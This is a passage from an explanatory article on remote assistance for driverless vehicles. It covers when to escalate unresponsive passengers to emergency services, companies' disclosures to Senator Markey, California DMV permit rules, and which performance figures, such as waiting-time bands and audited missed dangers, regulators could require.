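Suppose 1,000 passengers fail to respond, and five of them are seriously ill. If staff call 911 for all of them, crews make 995 wasted trips. At 20 minutes each, that is about 330 hours. The chance that any one passenger is ill is only 0.5 percent, so a call is worthwhile if

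0.005 × harm of missing an illness > 0.995 × cost of a wasted trip,

which means that a missed illness must be about 200 times as bad as a wasted trip. When the illness could be fatal, it may well be. A company with no other way of finding out should probably make the call.

But there are usually other ways to find out whether a passenger is asleep or ill. Suppose the car plays a loud alarm and a voice message for one minute, and this wakes 95 percent of the sleepers. About 50 sleepers and the five ill passengers remain, so one call in 11 is now for a real emergency. The wasted time falls from 330 hours to about 17. The five ill passengers wait a minute longer for help, which could matter a great deal in a cardiac arrest, so staff should skip the alarm if they can see that someone has collapsed or isn't breathing.

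The company has little reason to take this trouble, because it saves the fire department's time rather than its own. A crew that is waking a passenger can't go to a fire, so a false alarm can delay help for someone else. Caution at the Austin school bus would have made one car wait briefly, but here it occupies responders whom others need urgently. Marking every doubtful robot as urgent causes the same problem inside an operations centre, because the top of the queue soon includes hundreds of requests that could have waited.

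Escalation should start with the easiest check that could settle the doubt. For a sleeping passenger that is a loud noise, and for a doubtful request it may be a ten-second look through the robot's cameras.

### What companies told the Senate

Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox refused to tell Senator Markey's inquiry how often their remote staff intervene. They disclosed more about where those staff work and their qualifications. Waymo was the only one using remote assistants overseas, and a substantial share of its assistants had no US driving licence, according to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*. The delay on the link between car and assistant varied widely between companies, and each set its own threshold for an unsafe delay. Markey has urged NHTSA to investigate and is working on a bill.

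California's DMV already receives some of this information. To get a driverless permit, a company must submit a safety case, a structured argument that its vehicles are acceptably safe. It must describe what triggers a request for remote assistance, the response times, and the average and maximum delay on the link. But a company can describe a good system in its application and later run it badly. SFMTA has complained that the rules in general rely on descriptions when they should require records of performance.

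Companies' main argument against having to publish their request logs is commercial secrecy. That would justify keeping camera images and detailed software triggers private, but it's a weak reason to hide how long cars wait in public streets. The DMV's rules also let companies redact confidential business information, so a company could give the regulator information that its competitors wouldn't see.

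A better objection is that the number of requests can mislead. Suppose two fleets each meet 100 dangers. Fleet A's cars request help in 90 of them and send another 900 requests when there is no danger. Fleet B's cars request help in 50 and send another 50 when there is no danger. The published totals would be 990 for A and 100 for B, so B would look far more capable, although it had 50 silent failures and A had ten. A company under pressure to improve its total could make its cars less likely to request help, which regulators should not encourage.

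Waiting times are much safer to publish, as long as they aren't averages. If 9,900 cars get an answer in five seconds and 100 wait half an hour, the average is 23 seconds, which would appear to meet a 30-second limit. For officials' calls, SFMTA has proposed counting the answers in each time band. This would reveal the 100 long waits, and it would work equally well for requests from cars.

The number of missed dangers is the most useful figure and the hardest to collect, because a company has to go looking for them. If the law required only a count of known misses, the company that searched hardest would have the worst record. Companies should therefore also report how many requests they checked, so that a regulator can tell a company that found ten misses in 20,000 randomly chosen requests from one that found none in 50.
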